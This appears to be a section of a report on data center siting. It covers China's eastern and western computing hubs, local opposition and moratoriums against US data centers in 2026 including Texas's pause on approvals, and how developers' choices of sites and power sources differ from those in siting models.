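China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program, launched in February 2022, set up eight hubs. Four serve large urban markets around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu–Chongqing, and four are in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, where energy is cheaper.

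In December 2023 the Chinese government set a target of 20 ms for network delay between hubs by the end of 2025. If that means a round trip, the formula allows about 1,670 km of direct fiber, which is easily enough to link Beijing to Inner Mongolia and Guangzhou to Guizhou, but only just enough to link Shanghai to Chengdu. In 2024 China Mobile opened a long-distance route between Beijing and Inner Mongolia with channels of 400 gigabits per second. In August 2024 the National Data Administration said that links between the eastern and western hubs mostly met the target.

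Filling the buildings has been harder. The same agency reported that the eight hubs had 1.95 million server racks in June 2024 and that about 63 percent were in use. In July 2025 Reuters reported estimates that China's data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their computing capacity, and said the government was planning a network to sell the surplus. The two figures measure different things, because a rack in use can hold servers that are mostly idle. Both predate the jump in demand for AI chips in 2026.

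Local governments built many of these centers before they had customers, whereas OpenAI already had work waiting for the chips at Abilene. The lack of customers also fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that moving existing work west does not pay for a second building. Fast fiber made the western sites usable but did not create demand for them.

### Local opposition in 2026

Cheap power and a fast connection don't help much if the county refuses to rezone the land. Data Center Watch, which sells reports on political risk to data center projects, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March (*Q1 2026*). Lawmakers in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. New York has since imposed the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind,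 according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

Chang (2026) counts more than 300 local bans on US data centers since 2023, mostly from 2026 and mainly in the Midwest and South (*Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Tom's Hardware gives a higher total in *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*.

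Local moratoriums have had little effect on construction already under way. SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 GW of planned data centers in moratorium areas, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, were likely to be late. It expects 38 GW to open nationwide in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most bans don't cover the project's site, permit or timeline.

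The $130 billion figure is consistent with this because it includes projects stopped by zoning votes, lawsuits and withdrawals as well as by moratoriums. At Epoch AI's prices, that sum would buy about 5 GW of data centers with their servers, or 14 GW of buildings alone. When opposition stops a project, it is usually before construction starts. In October 2025, for example, Microsoft canceled a plan in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents organized against it.

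#### The pause in Texas

Texas had been one of the most welcoming states for data centers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until regulators and ERCOT had audited the data centers asking to join the grid (ABC13 Houston, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*, 2026). The order could delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others (KUT, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which gas turbines need (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, 2026).

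Texas regulators took 35 permitting actions for data centers in the weeks after the governor ordered a moratorium, according to two advocacy groups cited in Baddour (2026), *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. The state had resumed its environmental reviews by November 18, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). A one-gigawatt campus held up for those two months would have lost about $2.6 billion in chip rental.

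#### How opposition moves sites

Andrew Batson, who heads data center research at the property firm JLL, told Rabb and Banister that a developer pursuing ten sites may now win approval for five to seven. A developer who needs one campus by a fixed date therefore has a reason to pursue at least two sites. If the decisions are independent, the chance that both fail is 9 to 25 percent, compared with 30 to 50 percent for a single site. The extra applications add to the speculative requests in utilities' queues, so local opposition in one county can lengthen the wait for power in another.

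Data centers also face opposition in rural counties, where the Daily Yonder counted about 129 groups opposing them. A single project can dominate local finances there. A campus under construction in Port Washington, Wisconsin, for OpenAI and Oracle accounts for half of the town's tax base, according to a local adviser. Residents may more readily accept a campus on an existing industrial site with a spare grid connection, such as a closed coal plant, but no study has measured this.

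### Why builders depart from the models

Developers have moved away from crowded grids, in line with the models' general recommendation, but they have mostly chosen different locations from those in the models. In Qu and colleagues' model, much of the American overflow goes to Canada, whereas the seven American Stargate sites are in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. The model does not account for data security or connection dates.

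Newkirk and colleagues' model favors off-grid solar power in most of the country. Developers have mostly chosen gas:

| Power for the seven Stargate sites | Planned capacity |
|---|---|
| Gas generation on site | 4.2 GW |
| Grid | Up to 3.0 GW |
| Grid and gas on site | 1.2 GW |
| Other generation on site, type not announced | 1.2 GW |

In the model, a gas plant takes four years, but Crusoe avoided the wait for large turbines by contracting for 29 small ones for several projects. A gas site also needs far less land than a solar one. A broker at the property firm CBRE told Rabb and Banister that customers once rejected sites with a gas pipeline and now insist on one. Choosing gas also carries the permit risk that xAI ran into near Memphis, which the model's costs don't include.

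The locations of existing data centers best match the model by Shao and colleagues, which puts most of PJM's new capacity in Virginia. The match is partly a coincidence, because fiber and customers drew data centers there when they were small, while the model leaves out local congestion. Planned sites are a better guide to current decisions, but they include land that companies have bought without a power contract. The most reliable evidence is therefore where large campuses are already running.
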